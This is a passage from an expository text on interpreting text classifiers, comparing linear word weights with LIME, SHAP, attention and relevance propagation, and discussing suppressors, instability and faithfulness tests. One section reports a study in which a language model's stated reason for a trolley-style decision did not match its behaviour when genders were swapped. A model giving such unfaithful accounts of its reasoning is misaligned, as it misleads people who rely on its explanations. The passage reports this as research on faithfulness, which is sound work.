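Few people would use simple models if they were much less accurate, however easy they were to check. Rudin calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as "contentious".

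The theoretical argument against a trade-off comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They start from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Formally, it contains every model f in some class for which

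L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where L̂ is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the best model in the class, and θ is how much worse a model may be and still count as good.

If this set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones. A version of this has been proved under three conditions. The set must contain many models that differ considerably from one another. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some small distance δ. The loss must also change smoothly, so that similar models have similar losses. If several good complex models are all more than 2δ apart, each has a simple model within δ, and no two can share the same one, because they would then be at most 2δ apart. So there are at least as many simple models as there are complex models in this group, all with nearly the same loss.

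The number of simple models needed depends on how large the set of good models is. In one of the paper's examples, the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is good, 526 simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that the best of them will do nearly as well as the best model in the class. If only 0.1% is good, it takes 5,156. The paper says that the random sample is artificial and that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice.

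*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set of near-best models is often large. When outcomes are partly random, complex models fit the randomness and do badly on new data. Analysts then restrict their search to simpler models, a larger share of which are close to the best. For example, on a loan-default dataset with 23 features per applicant, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues got 72.0% accuracy from a linear SVM, 72.2% from an eight-layer neural network and 73.8% from the best model, which was interpretable. Results varied by two or three points between test splits, so these differences mean little.

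### Does the argument apply to text?

Rudin, the best-known advocate of interpretable models, doesn't think that they match neural networks on text in general. In her 2025 paper, she groups language with computer vision as fields where the label is not random. For example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. In such fields, she writes, neural networks have proved superior and SVMs "are rarely used". Rudin and colleagues likewise treat transformers as an obvious choice for text. People who cite her in support of word-count classifiers therefore need a further argument.

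The amount of noise in a text classification task depends on the label as well as the text. Readers can tell from a news story whether it concerns a company acquisition, but they can't settle whether a hotel review is invented just by reading it. Lai and Tan point out that a liar could copy a genuine review word for word, so the same text would belong in both classes. Such tasks are more like predicting loan defaults than recognising chairs.

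Admissions essays may be another example. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) reexamined 238,892 college application essays that earlier research had used to predict facts about the applicants. Newer methods didn't improve meaningfully on the older, more interpretable ones. The noise argument would lead us to expect this, because an essay contains limited information about its writer. The researchers explicitly extend Rudin's position to sociology, and warn against assuming that the method that tops computer science benchmarks will be best for every question.

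A large set of good models can result from noise, but Rudin and colleagues note that it also occurs when the classes are far apart, as with handwritten digits, where almost any method works. Some topic classification may be similar. The perfect separation in most of Joachims's categories suggests this, although with ten thousand features it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The condition most likely to fail on text is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. When the label depends on word order, as in the example of the clean room and the clean lobby, no linear classifier on single words is close to a good model.

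Even where all the conditions hold, the argument doesn't cover a list of 10,000 weights, because Rudin uses "simple" to mean that a model fits on an index card. It also doesn't cover linear students, which are linear classifiers trained to imitate a more complex model. The complex model's outputs contain no noise, and Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in that case. A later section compares the accuracy of word-count models and neural networks directly.

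Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, offer a different defence for using linear models in new settings. They assume that the linear part of the true relationship stays the same and the nonlinear part changes. Suppose a nonlinear pattern adds 1 to the outcome in the training data but only 0.4 in the new setting. A linear model that ignores the pattern is off by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16. A flexible model that learned it is off by 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36. If the pattern adds 0.7 in the new setting, the flexible model has the smaller squared error, 0.09 against 0.49, and if it adds 0.5, the two errors are equal.

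This defence doesn't apply when the unstable pattern is itself linear, as they acknowledge, and unstable patterns in word counts often are. A classifier that treats *Chicago* as evidence that a review is invented, like the toy one in the previous section, has learned a linear rule that is useless for hotels in Boston.

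## What do the word weights show that explanations of neural networks do not?

The weights of a linear classifier show exactly how removing any word from a text would change the text's score. Explanations of neural networks generally can't do this, because the effect of removing one word depends on which other words are there. These explanations are estimates or summaries, and two methods often pick out different words for the same network. Exact numbers can still be hard to read, and in one comparison a network's explanations rated higher than an SVM's.

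### Two ways to read a linear model

One way to read a linear classifier is to list the words with the largest weights for each class, which describes the model as a whole. The other is to list how much each word in a single text contributes to that text's score.

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) lists the words with the largest weights in a linear SVM that sorted web pages into adult and non-adult, so that advertisers could keep their ads off the adult ones. The model had a vocabulary of 73,730 words and classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. The ten words with the largest weights for adult pages include *welcome*, *enter* and *age*, which makes sense because many such sites open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age.

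However, the list explains individual decisions poorly. *Porn* comes after about 700 words with larger weights, and *xxx* after about 10,000. Martens and Provost counted a page as explained if removing some of the words on the list would change its label. They needed more than 2,000 words to explain half the pages.

Ranking words by weight and ranking them by contribution can give different results, because a contribution also depends on the word's value in the text. Suppose *luxury* has a weight of −2 and *my* a weight of −0.6. In a review that uses *my* several times, *my* might have a value of 0.5 and *luxury* 0.1. *My* then contributes −0.3 and *luxury* −0.2. TF-IDF can also change the ranking. When Martens and Provost multiplied each weight by the word's idf, only *welcome* and *permanently* stayed in the top ten.

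In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) ranked the words in 1,165 messages from online discussion groups by contribution and again by squared weight. The top word was the same in 50.9% of the messages, and the top four words were the same in 1.6%. Part of the disagreement comes from squaring, which removes the minus sign from the weights of words that count against a class.

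The constant b doesn't belong to any word. Arras and colleagues divide it equally among the words in the text. This doesn't change how the words rank by contribution, but it can change the sign of a small contribution.

### The smallest set of words that changes the decision

A list of contributions doesn't show how many of the words were needed for the decision. Martens and Provost therefore look for a set of words such that removing all of them changes the label, and removing only some of them doesn't. Suppose a hotel review contains four words with these contributions, b is −0.3, and a positive score means genuine:

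| Word | Contribution | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| floor | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| bathroom | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| small | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| husband | −0.4 | 1.3 |

The score is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. Removing any single word leaves the score above zero, so the label stays the same. Removing both *floor* and *bathroom* lowers the score to −0.4, which changes the label to invented. Removing *floor* and *small* also changes the label, with a score of −0.2, so a text can have more than one smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

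For a linear classifier with two classes, it is easy to find a smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. One removes words in order of their contribution to the score, largest first, until the label changes. Each removal lowers the score by the same amount regardless of which words are already gone, so if removing the top two words doesn't change the label, removing any other two won't either. Martens and Provost proved the general case and showed why the proof fails for nonlinear models, where their search may miss a smaller set.

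The proof assumes that removing a word does not change the values of the other words. If the software rescales the shortened text to unit length, all the remaining contributions increase by the same factor, and this can change which sets work.

Martens and Provost found an explanation of 30 words or fewer for 84% of the web pages they tried to explain, and the smallest explanations averaged 15 words. Fifteen words is a tiny part of the vocabulary, but about twice as many items as people can easily keep in mind. Pages that the SVM had wrongly labelled adult needed about nine words, so the explanations were shorter for some of the cases where a checker most needs them. The method also works on adult pages that the SVM missed. The SVM would have labelled one of these adult if the page hadn't contained *watch* and *bikini*.

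### How LIME explains a network

LIME, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some of its words removed at random.
2. Run the network on every copy and record its output, such as the probability that the review is genuine.
3. Give the copies that are closer to the original text more influence on the next step.
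4. Fit a small linear model, with perhaps ten words, that predicts the network's outputs from the words present in each copy. The weights of this small model are the explanation.

In symbols, the fourth step looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the network's output for it, and π(z) is its influence.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains that LIME makes each altered copy of a text by picking at random how many distinct words to remove and which ones, then deleting every occurrence of them. The average copy is therefore missing about half of the text's vocabulary, and much of what the network has to classify reads nothing like ordinary text.

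A made-up network that classifies the phrase "not bad" shows how LIME can give positive weight to both words, as it did in Ribeiro and colleagues' own example. The outputs are probabilities that the text is favourable, and for simplicity all four versions have equal influence:

| Words present | Network's output | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.55 |
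| bad | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting linear model has a constant of 0.25 and weights of 0.3 for *not* and 0.1 for *bad*. But removing *not* from *not bad* lowers the network's output by 0.8 rather than 0.3, and *bad* on its own makes the text look unfavourable despite its positive weight. The linear model cannot match the network because each word's effect in the network depends on whether the other is present.

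Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model and showing users the result.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so the right answers were known. LIME found over 90% of those words. A removal method similar to that of Martens and Provost did much worse on the trees, where deleting one word often does not change the prediction. The test shows that LIME can find the right words in small models, but it is weaker evidence about BERT, for which nobody knows the right words.

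When the model is linear, the score LIME gives each word is approximately proportional to the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). To estimate these scores, LIME by default classifies 5,000 altered copies of the text. For a linear SVM, one multiplication per word gives the exact contributions, so LIME is a slower way to get an estimate of them.

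### SHAP, attention and relevance propagation

SHAP measures how much the output changes when a word is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the words could be added, starting from an empty text. In the "not bad" example, adding *not* to an empty text changes the output by −0.2, and adding it after *bad* changes it by 0.8, so *not* gets the average, 0.3. *Bad* gets 0.1. The two shares add up to the difference between 0.9, the output for the phrase, and 0.5, the output for an empty text, but neither share is the effect of removing that word from the phrase. A long text has too many possible orders to try, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

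Attention weights are the weights many neural networks use when they average the numbers that represent each word. They are never negative, so they can't show which class a word counts towards. BERT has many sets of them, so someone has to choose which to display.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's score for a class among the input words. It works back from the output, and at each layer it splits the score among the units roughly in proportion to what each supplied to the next layer. For a linear SVM, this gives each word its weight times its count, plus an equal share of the bias b. For a network, the result also depends on rules that the method's designers chose. For example, where a network keeps only the largest of several values, that value receives all of the score passed back at that point.

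| Method | Shows which class a word favours | Adds up to the model's output | Equals the effect of removing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in a linear model | Yes | Yes, with b | Yes |
| LIME | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes, with a starting value | Not in general |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

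### How far the methods agree

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the words that different models and methods single out as important. They trained linear SVMs, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM with attention (an older neural network that reads a text word by word), and BERT. The texts were Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and 1,200 of the hotel reviews.

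For each text, they used LIME, SHAP and the model's own numbers to make separate lists of up to ten important words. The model's own numbers were the absolute values of the weights for the SVM and attention weights for the two neural networks. The overlap between two lists is the number of words on both divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten with five words in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

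On the Yelp reviews, using each model's own numbers, the top ten words of the standard SVM overlapped with those of the other models as follows:

| Other model | Overlap with the SVM |
|---|---|
| SVM with an L1 penalty | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.26 |
| BERT | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.18 means that two lists share about three of their ten words. The overlap between the two neural networks was also low, at 0.21. For a review of a burrito restaurant, the SVM's list includes *fresh*, *favorite*, *quick*, *sauce* and *seating*. BERT's attention list shares only *quick* with it and also includes a full stop.

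LIME made the lists for the SVM and the LSTM more alike, probably because it uses only a model's outputs. But when Lai and colleagues applied different methods to the same model, the lists differed most for the neural networks. In the burrito review, LIME's list for BERT and BERT's own attention list share only one word, *enough*. Someone checking BERT has no obvious way to tell which list is right.

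On the hotel reviews, the important words for the SVM and the LSTM overlapped no more when the models gave the same label than when they gave different labels. Longer texts generally had less overlap.

Adjectives mattered more for sentiment than for detecting invented reviews. The LSTM relied heavily on nouns in the hotel reviews. Pronouns were not consistently important in those reviews, even though *my* is near the top of Ott and colleagues' list. The important words varied more from text to text for the neural networks than for the SVM or XGBoost.

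Some of the disagreement about the SVM comes from how Lai and colleagues set up the comparison. They ranked its words by weight, while LIME estimates something closer to contributions. *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance* reports that they also gave LIME only the SVM's decisions, coded as 0.999 or 0.001, and not its scores. If removing a word lowered the score from 2 to 1, the decision stayed the same, so LIME received the same value as before. The results therefore probably understate how well LIME can recover a linear model's contributions.

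### A higher score for the network

A study that Arras and colleagues first released in 2016 is less favourable to the SVM. They trained a linear SVM and several convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of words, to sort messages into 20 discussion groups. The SVM got 80.1% of the test messages right and the best network got 80.2%, but Arras and colleagues concluded that the network was more explainable.

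The explanatory power index starts with relevance propagation, which scores the words in each message for the class that the model predicted. These scores are combined into a list of numbers that summarises the message. The messages are then split into two halves, and each message in one half is labelled by a vote among the most similar messages in the other. The index is the share of messages labelled correctly. It was 0.808 for the best network and 0.798 for the SVM, a difference that was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

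The index is weak evidence of whether a person can check either model, and no people took part in the experiment. The network's 0.808 depends on 300 relevance scores per word, one for each number that represents the word inside the network, but a reader looking at highlighted text sees only one. When Arras and colleagues reduced the network's scores to one per word, its index fell to 0.785, below the SVM's.

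Because the word scores are for the predicted class, messages with the same prediction will tend to have similar summaries. A model could then get an index close to its accuracy even if a reader could learn very little from the individual scores. Both models' indices are indeed within about one point of their accuracy.

The study's highlighted messages are more relevant to checking the classifiers. In a message about space travel, the SVM counts *the*, *is* and *of* heavily for or against the medicine group, and it counts *sickness* against medicine. The name *Henry* counts strongly towards the space group, which contains 79% of the name's occurrences in the training messages. The network's highlights are sparser and fall mostly on words related to the topic.

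The SVM's odd highlights, which Arras and colleagues treat as a weakness, accurately show that the model uses *the* and *Henry*. Relying on such words is a weakness of the model, and a person looking for bad rules needs to know about it. The network's cleaner highlights may mean that it relies less on such words, or that relevance propagation missed some of what the network uses. Deletion tests give the method some support, since removing the words it ranked highest reduced the networks' accuracy much faster than removing random words. A later section covers experiments on whether people do better with an SVM's highlights or with BERT's.

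### Explanations that language models write

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights but may not match how the models reached those answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to these explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same question. By contrast, a trained SVM always gives the same text the same score.

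Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the decision for a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The benefit of the explanation is

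(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the benefit is 25%. The actual benefits ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they make decisions.

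But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models made a wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The full weights of a linear classifier would score 100% on this measure, because a computer could calculate every decision from them. Ten highlighted words would score lower.

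In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave ten open language models a task much like finding the smallest set of words. The models, which had between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, had to edit a text as little as possible so that their own label for it would change. Each model then classified its edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A two-class linear classifier requires no guesswork, because removing words in order of contribution will change the label if removing any words can.

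Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and matched the evidence that human annotators had marked more closely, so the explanations looked better to a human reader. But the edits changed the models' labels less often, which means the explanations were less accurate about the models.

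## What do the word weights hide?

A word's weight shows exactly how the word affects the score, but not how strongly the word is associated with the class. Training sets all the weights together, so each one depends on which other words are in the vocabulary and how often the words occur together. Two words equally associated with the class can have very different weights, and a word with no association can have a large one. People also misread weights because of how software scales them and how displays truncate them.

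### Words that occur together share a weight

The toy classifier learned weights of −1 for *chicago* and 1 for *bathroom* from one invented and one genuine review. Suppose the genuine review also contains *location*, and b stays at zero. The conditions are now

−w(chicago) ≥ 1 and w(bathroom) + w(location) ≥ 1.

Any two weights that add up to 1 meet the second condition. Their squares add up to 0.5 if both are ½, and to 1 if one is 1 and the other 0, so the L2 penalty favours the equal split. *Bathroom* has lost half its weight, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. If five words always occurred together, each would get 0.2, and *chicago* would look five times as important as any of them.

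An L1 penalty may instead drop *location* altogether, and a reader might conclude that the word doesn't matter. *A Bayesian network approach to feature selection in mass spectrometry data* reports this problem in leukaemia data, where standard selection methods picked one feature from a correlated group and left out the others.

A partial remedy is to group words that occur together and add up their weights. Someone has to judge where each group ends, because these words appear together only some of the time.

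Explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. Suppose a network gives a review a 0.9 probability of being genuine if it contains *bathroom*, *location* or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both a score of zero. SHAP gives each word 0.2, half of what it would get in a review without the other.

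### Words that cancel out noise

A suppressor is a feature that improves a model's predictions although it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose guests who liked a hotel write *great* more often, but wordy guests also write it more often, whatever they thought of the hotel. The number of times they write *the* depends only on how wordy they are. Four reviews might have these counts:

| Review | *great* | *the* | *great* minus *the* |
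|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable, long | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Unfavourable, short | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Unfavourable, long | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In a set of four guest reviews, *the* appears twice on average in both the favourable and the unfavourable ones, so its count alone doesn't indicate the guest's opinion. The count of *great* can't separate the classes by itself either, because one favourable and one unfavourable review each contain it twice. An SVM trained on these reviews gives *great* a weight of 1 and *the* a weight of −1. The negative weight corrects for wordiness, and the SVM classifies all four reviews correctly. But anyone reading the weights would think that *the* is as strong a sign of a bad review as *great* is of a good one.

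If someone then removed *the* from the model as an obviously bad rule, only *great* would be left, and no cut-off would get more than three of the four reviews right. The heavy weights on *the* and *of* in Arras and colleagues' SVM could be corrections of this kind or chance patterns, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

Scaling texts to equal length removes much of the effect of wordiness, but not the effects of other suppressors. For example, if guests at hotels with a pool write *relaxing* whether or not they enjoyed their stay, *pool* may get a negative weight to offset the positive weight of *relaxing*.

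The standard analysis comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. In one of their examples, two sensors record a brain in two conditions, and only the first sensor's average reading differs between the conditions. Because the sensors' noise is correlated, the best possible linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Using both sensors raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The second sensor's large weight is therefore not a training error, but a surgeon who relied on it would cut in the wrong place.

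Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula for this situation. If the noise in the informative feature has standard deviation s₁, the noise in the uninformative one has s₂, and the correlation between them is c, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With equal noise and a correlation of 0.8, the uninformative feature gets −0.8 times the weight of the informative one. If the uninformative feature has half as much noise as the informative one, it gets −1.6 times the weight. A negative correlation makes the ratio positive, so the uninformative feature can look like evidence for either class.

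### Patterns instead of weights

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to compute what they call a pattern. For one score, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σw = Cov(x, f(x))

where Σ contains the covariances between all pairs of features. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when there is no such tendency. A word's entry in the pattern is thus the covariance between its value and the model's score across the training texts.

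In the four reviews, *great* has a variance of 2, *the* has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights of 1 for *great* and −1 for *the*, the pattern is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for *great* and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for *the*. This correctly indicates that only *great* is related to the guests' opinions. Patterns also undo weight sharing. For *chicago*, *bathroom* and *location*, the weights are −1, ½ and ½, but the pattern is −½, ½ and ½.

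Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each, where they knew which sensors carried the signal. They compared weights and patterns from logistic regression with the truth:

| What they compared with the true signal | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns, with any of these penalties | 0.96 to 0.99 |

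Penalties helped, but even the short list of weights from L1 included sensors with no signal. A shorter word list is easier to read, but it can likewise contain suppressors.

Patterns take little computation, because one pass through the training texts gives the covariance of every word with the score. But they require the training texts, which someone with only the finished model may not have. Their quality also depends on the model, because if noise remains in its scores, features related to that noise will show up in the pattern.

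The more serious limitation is that a pattern describes the data more than the model. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which anyone could compute without training a classifier. This doesn't hold exactly for an SVM, but a pattern should still mostly show which words are more common in which class. A pattern is also unsuitable for predicting the model's output. If a reviewer adds another *the*, the toy classifier's score falls by 1, as the weight implies, even though the pattern is zero for that word.

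A person needs both the weight and the pattern to judge whether a rule is bad. A large weight with a pattern near zero suggests that the word is a suppressor, and deleting it will probably reduce accuracy. If the pattern is also large, the word is associated with the class in the training data, and the person still has to judge whether that association will hold in other data.

### Do explanations of neural networks avoid suppressors?

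Explanation methods often fail to separate features related to the class from unrelated ones. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested this with linear classifiers trained on small artificial images, where it was known which pixels were related to the class. The paper measured how well each method ranked those pixels above the unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP and relevance propagation did moderately well, and patterns were nearly perfect when the signal was strong. Relevance propagation gave more importance to a corner that contained only noise than to one that contained only signal.

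Wilming and colleagues show that removing a suppressor increases a model's error, just as removing *the* did in the four reviews. An explanation that highlights the suppressor therefore passes a test that deletes the highlighted features, so the test doesn't expose the problem.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude that calling linear models "interpretable" is misleading, since nobody can interpret their weights without knowing how the data arose. In their example, a hiring model has a weight on sex. The model might be using sex to predict job performance, or it might be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, which would make its output depend less on sex. These two cases call for opposite responses, but the weight alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

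This is a strong objection to judging a model from its weights alone, but it depends on counting a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Wilming and colleagues (2021) accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging, and they say that the size of the suppressor problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. Their simulated images have correlated noise in every pixel, whereas most words are absent from most texts. However, in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of interpreting brain-imaging weights to high correlations and large numbers of features, and word counts have both.

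The remedy has versions for nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start with a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and then compute how each input feature varies with that explanation's output among nearby training examples. This reduced false positives on images with known answers. The method needs enough training examples near the input being explained, and they warn that the calculation can break down when data are sparse or high-dimensional, and word counts are both.

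### One review can change the list

Words that share a weight can also swap places when the training data change slightly. Take the toy set with *chicago*, *bathroom* and *location*, where the weights are −1, ½ and ½, and add one more genuine review:

| Added genuine review contains | *chicago* | *bathroom* | *location* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review added) | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| Only *bathroom* | −1 | 1 | 0 |
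| Only *location* | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three classifiers give the original two reviews the same scores, but a reader would conclude from one classifier's weights that bathrooms matter and location doesn't, and from another's that the reverse is true.

The weights of rare words are unstable because they depend on few texts. A common way to test stability is to retrain the model on random samples of the original data, each drawn with repeats allowed and containing as many texts as the original. Each text has about a 37% chance of being left out of a given sample, so a word that occurs in only one text is missing from about 37% of the samples, and a word that occurs in three is missing from about 5%. TF-IDF makes this worse by giving rare words larger values, so a small change in their weights has more effect.

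In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, weights varied much more than patterns from one dataset to the next. This was partly because the noise also changed between datasets, which made the simulations a harsher test than resampling. But they report that in practice, too, recordings of one person in one session gave considerably different weights and fairly stable patterns.

Lai and colleagues' comparison gives a hint for text. Their L1 and L2 SVMs had an overlap of 0.76, so one or two of the ten words differed just because of the penalty. Lai and colleagues didn't retrain on resampled reviews, which could change more of the words. Across the different models and methods, agreement was not much better for the top word or two than for longer lists, so trimming a list to its first few words doesn't avoid the problem.

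The remedy is to train the SVM on perhaps 100 resamples and report how often each word appears on the list. At one second per training run, this takes less than two minutes. The display becomes more complicated, though, because it shows a range for each word instead of a single number.

The same check is possible for a fine-tuned transformer but requires training a much larger model 100 times. Explanations of the transformer's predictions can also be unstable even when the network stays the same. LIME's explanations depend on a random sample of altered texts, and Wilming and colleagues cite earlier work in which LIME and SHAP gave dissimilar explanations for similar inputs.

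### The words below the cut-off

Ten highlighted words can point to the wrong label, as an earlier example showed. This is the full sum for such a review, with 100 distinct words and b at zero:

| Words | Number | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted, towards genuine | 7 | 0.90 |
| Highlighted, towards invented | 3 | −0.30 |
| Not highlighted, towards genuine | 30 | 0.35 |
| Not highlighted, towards invented | 60 | −1.15 |
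| All words | 100 | −0.20 |

The ten highlighted words favour "genuine" by 0.60, but the classifier labels the review "invented". A reader who saw both might think the software was broken.

A list of the ten words that contribute most to a score is more likely to miss an important influence when the model splits weight among words that usually occur together. Suppose a review contains 20 such words, each contributing −0.04. None of them makes the top ten, but their combined contribution of −0.8 is the largest influence on the score.

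The display can easily avoid this trap by adding one line: "90 other words: −0.80". The reader then knows that the highlighted words don't explain the decision, but still doesn't know what does. Listing all 100 contributions would be complete but would take much longer to read.

Explanations of neural networks have the same problem when they show only the top words. SHAP values add up to the network's output, so a display could also include a remainder. A ten-word LIME explanation has no exact remainder because its weights don't generally add up to the output.

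### A weight has no fixed unit

A word adds its weight times its value to the document's score, and the value depends on how the software scaled the counts. In the sentence about the clean room and the lobby, *lobby* occurs once and has a TF-IDF value of 0.64, while *was* occurs twice and has a value of 0.39. If both words had a weight of 0.5, the single *lobby* would add 0.32 to the score and each *was* would add about 0.10, so the same weight has about three times the effect per occurrence for the rarer word.

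A word's contribution also depends on document length. In the earlier example, *lobby* had a weight of 0.8 and contributed 0.51 to the short sentence's score. In a review with 99 other words, each with a value of 2 before length scaling, *lobby* would have a value of 0.20 and contribute only 0.16.

Even a word with a weight of zero can change the score. Adding such a word, as rare as *lobby*, to the short sentence makes the text's vector longer, so the software divides every value by a larger number. The contribution of *lobby* falls from 0.51 to 0.43 and that of *clean* shrinks from −0.21 to −0.18, which lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.15. With length scaling, a contribution is still a word's exact share of the score, but deleting the word would no longer change the score by exactly that amount.

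A display can avoid most of this confusion by showing each word's contribution to one text's score instead of the weights for the whole model. Software can measure the effect of deleting a word by removing it, rescaling and recomputing the score, which takes almost no time. A developer could also skip length scaling, but this can reduce accuracy.

Patterns don't solve the scaling problem, because a covariance is larger for words whose values vary more. Dividing the covariance by the amount of variation gives a correlation, which doesn't depend on units but is more sensitive to noise. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, the plain correlation between each sensor and the label matched the true signal less well (0.87) than patterns did.

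LIME and SHAP largely avoid this problem on text because they usually measure how much the model's output differs with and without a word.

### One weight for every context

A single-word classifier can't represent negation properly. Suppose it has to label four phrases, where g, d and n are the weights of *good*, *bad* and *not*:

| Phrase | Correct label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| good | favourable | g + b > 0 |
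| bad | unfavourable | d + b < 0 |
| not good | unfavourable | g + n + b < 0 |
| not bad | favourable | d + n + b > 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives g + d + n + 2b > 0. Adding the middle two gives g + d + n + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no set of weights classifies all four phrases correctly, however much training data there is.

A word with several senses gets only one weight. Hotel guests, for example, complain about cold rooms but praise cold beer. If *cold* occurs 30 times in unfavourable reviews and 10 times in favourable ones, and the two classes have the same number of words, naive Bayes gives it a weight of log(10/30), or −1.1. The word then lowers the score of "cold beer by the pool" by 1.1 points. A person who sees *cold* highlighted in "cold room" may think the classifier recognised the complaint, but *cold* has the same weight in "cold beer".

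Word pairs help with both. Weights of 1 for *good*, −1 for *bad*, 0 for *not*, −2 for *not good* and 2 for *not bad* label all four phrases correctly. But pairs enlarge the vocabulary, and *good* still has a weight of 1 in *not good*, where it helps to express the opposite. Pairs also miss the negation in *not at all good*, because *not* and *good* aren't adjacent. The next section examines how much this reduces accuracy on sentiment.

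Neural networks can use context, but a list of highlighted words doesn't show when they do, so the explanation can leave out information the network had. A linear classifier on single words uses no context, so the list omits none.

### Why does *Chicago* count as invented?

Even a stable weight on an informative word records only an association in the training data. *Chicago* is among the words that Ott and colleagues' most accurate model weighted most heavily towards invented reviews, and any of four explanations could produce that weight. Liars may name the city because they have few real details, or because they want the review to show up in searches. Genuine guests may leave it out because they are writing on a page about a Chicago hotel. Or the writers paid to invent reviews may have repeated what they had just seen on the hotel's website, in which case the weight reflects the experiment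 more than lying.

An association is also weak evidence about a single review. Suppose half the invented reviews mention Chicago and a quarter of the genuine ones do. Two thirds of the reviews that mention Chicago would be invented in a collection with equal numbers of each kind, but fewer than 10% would be on a website where 5% of all reviews are invented.

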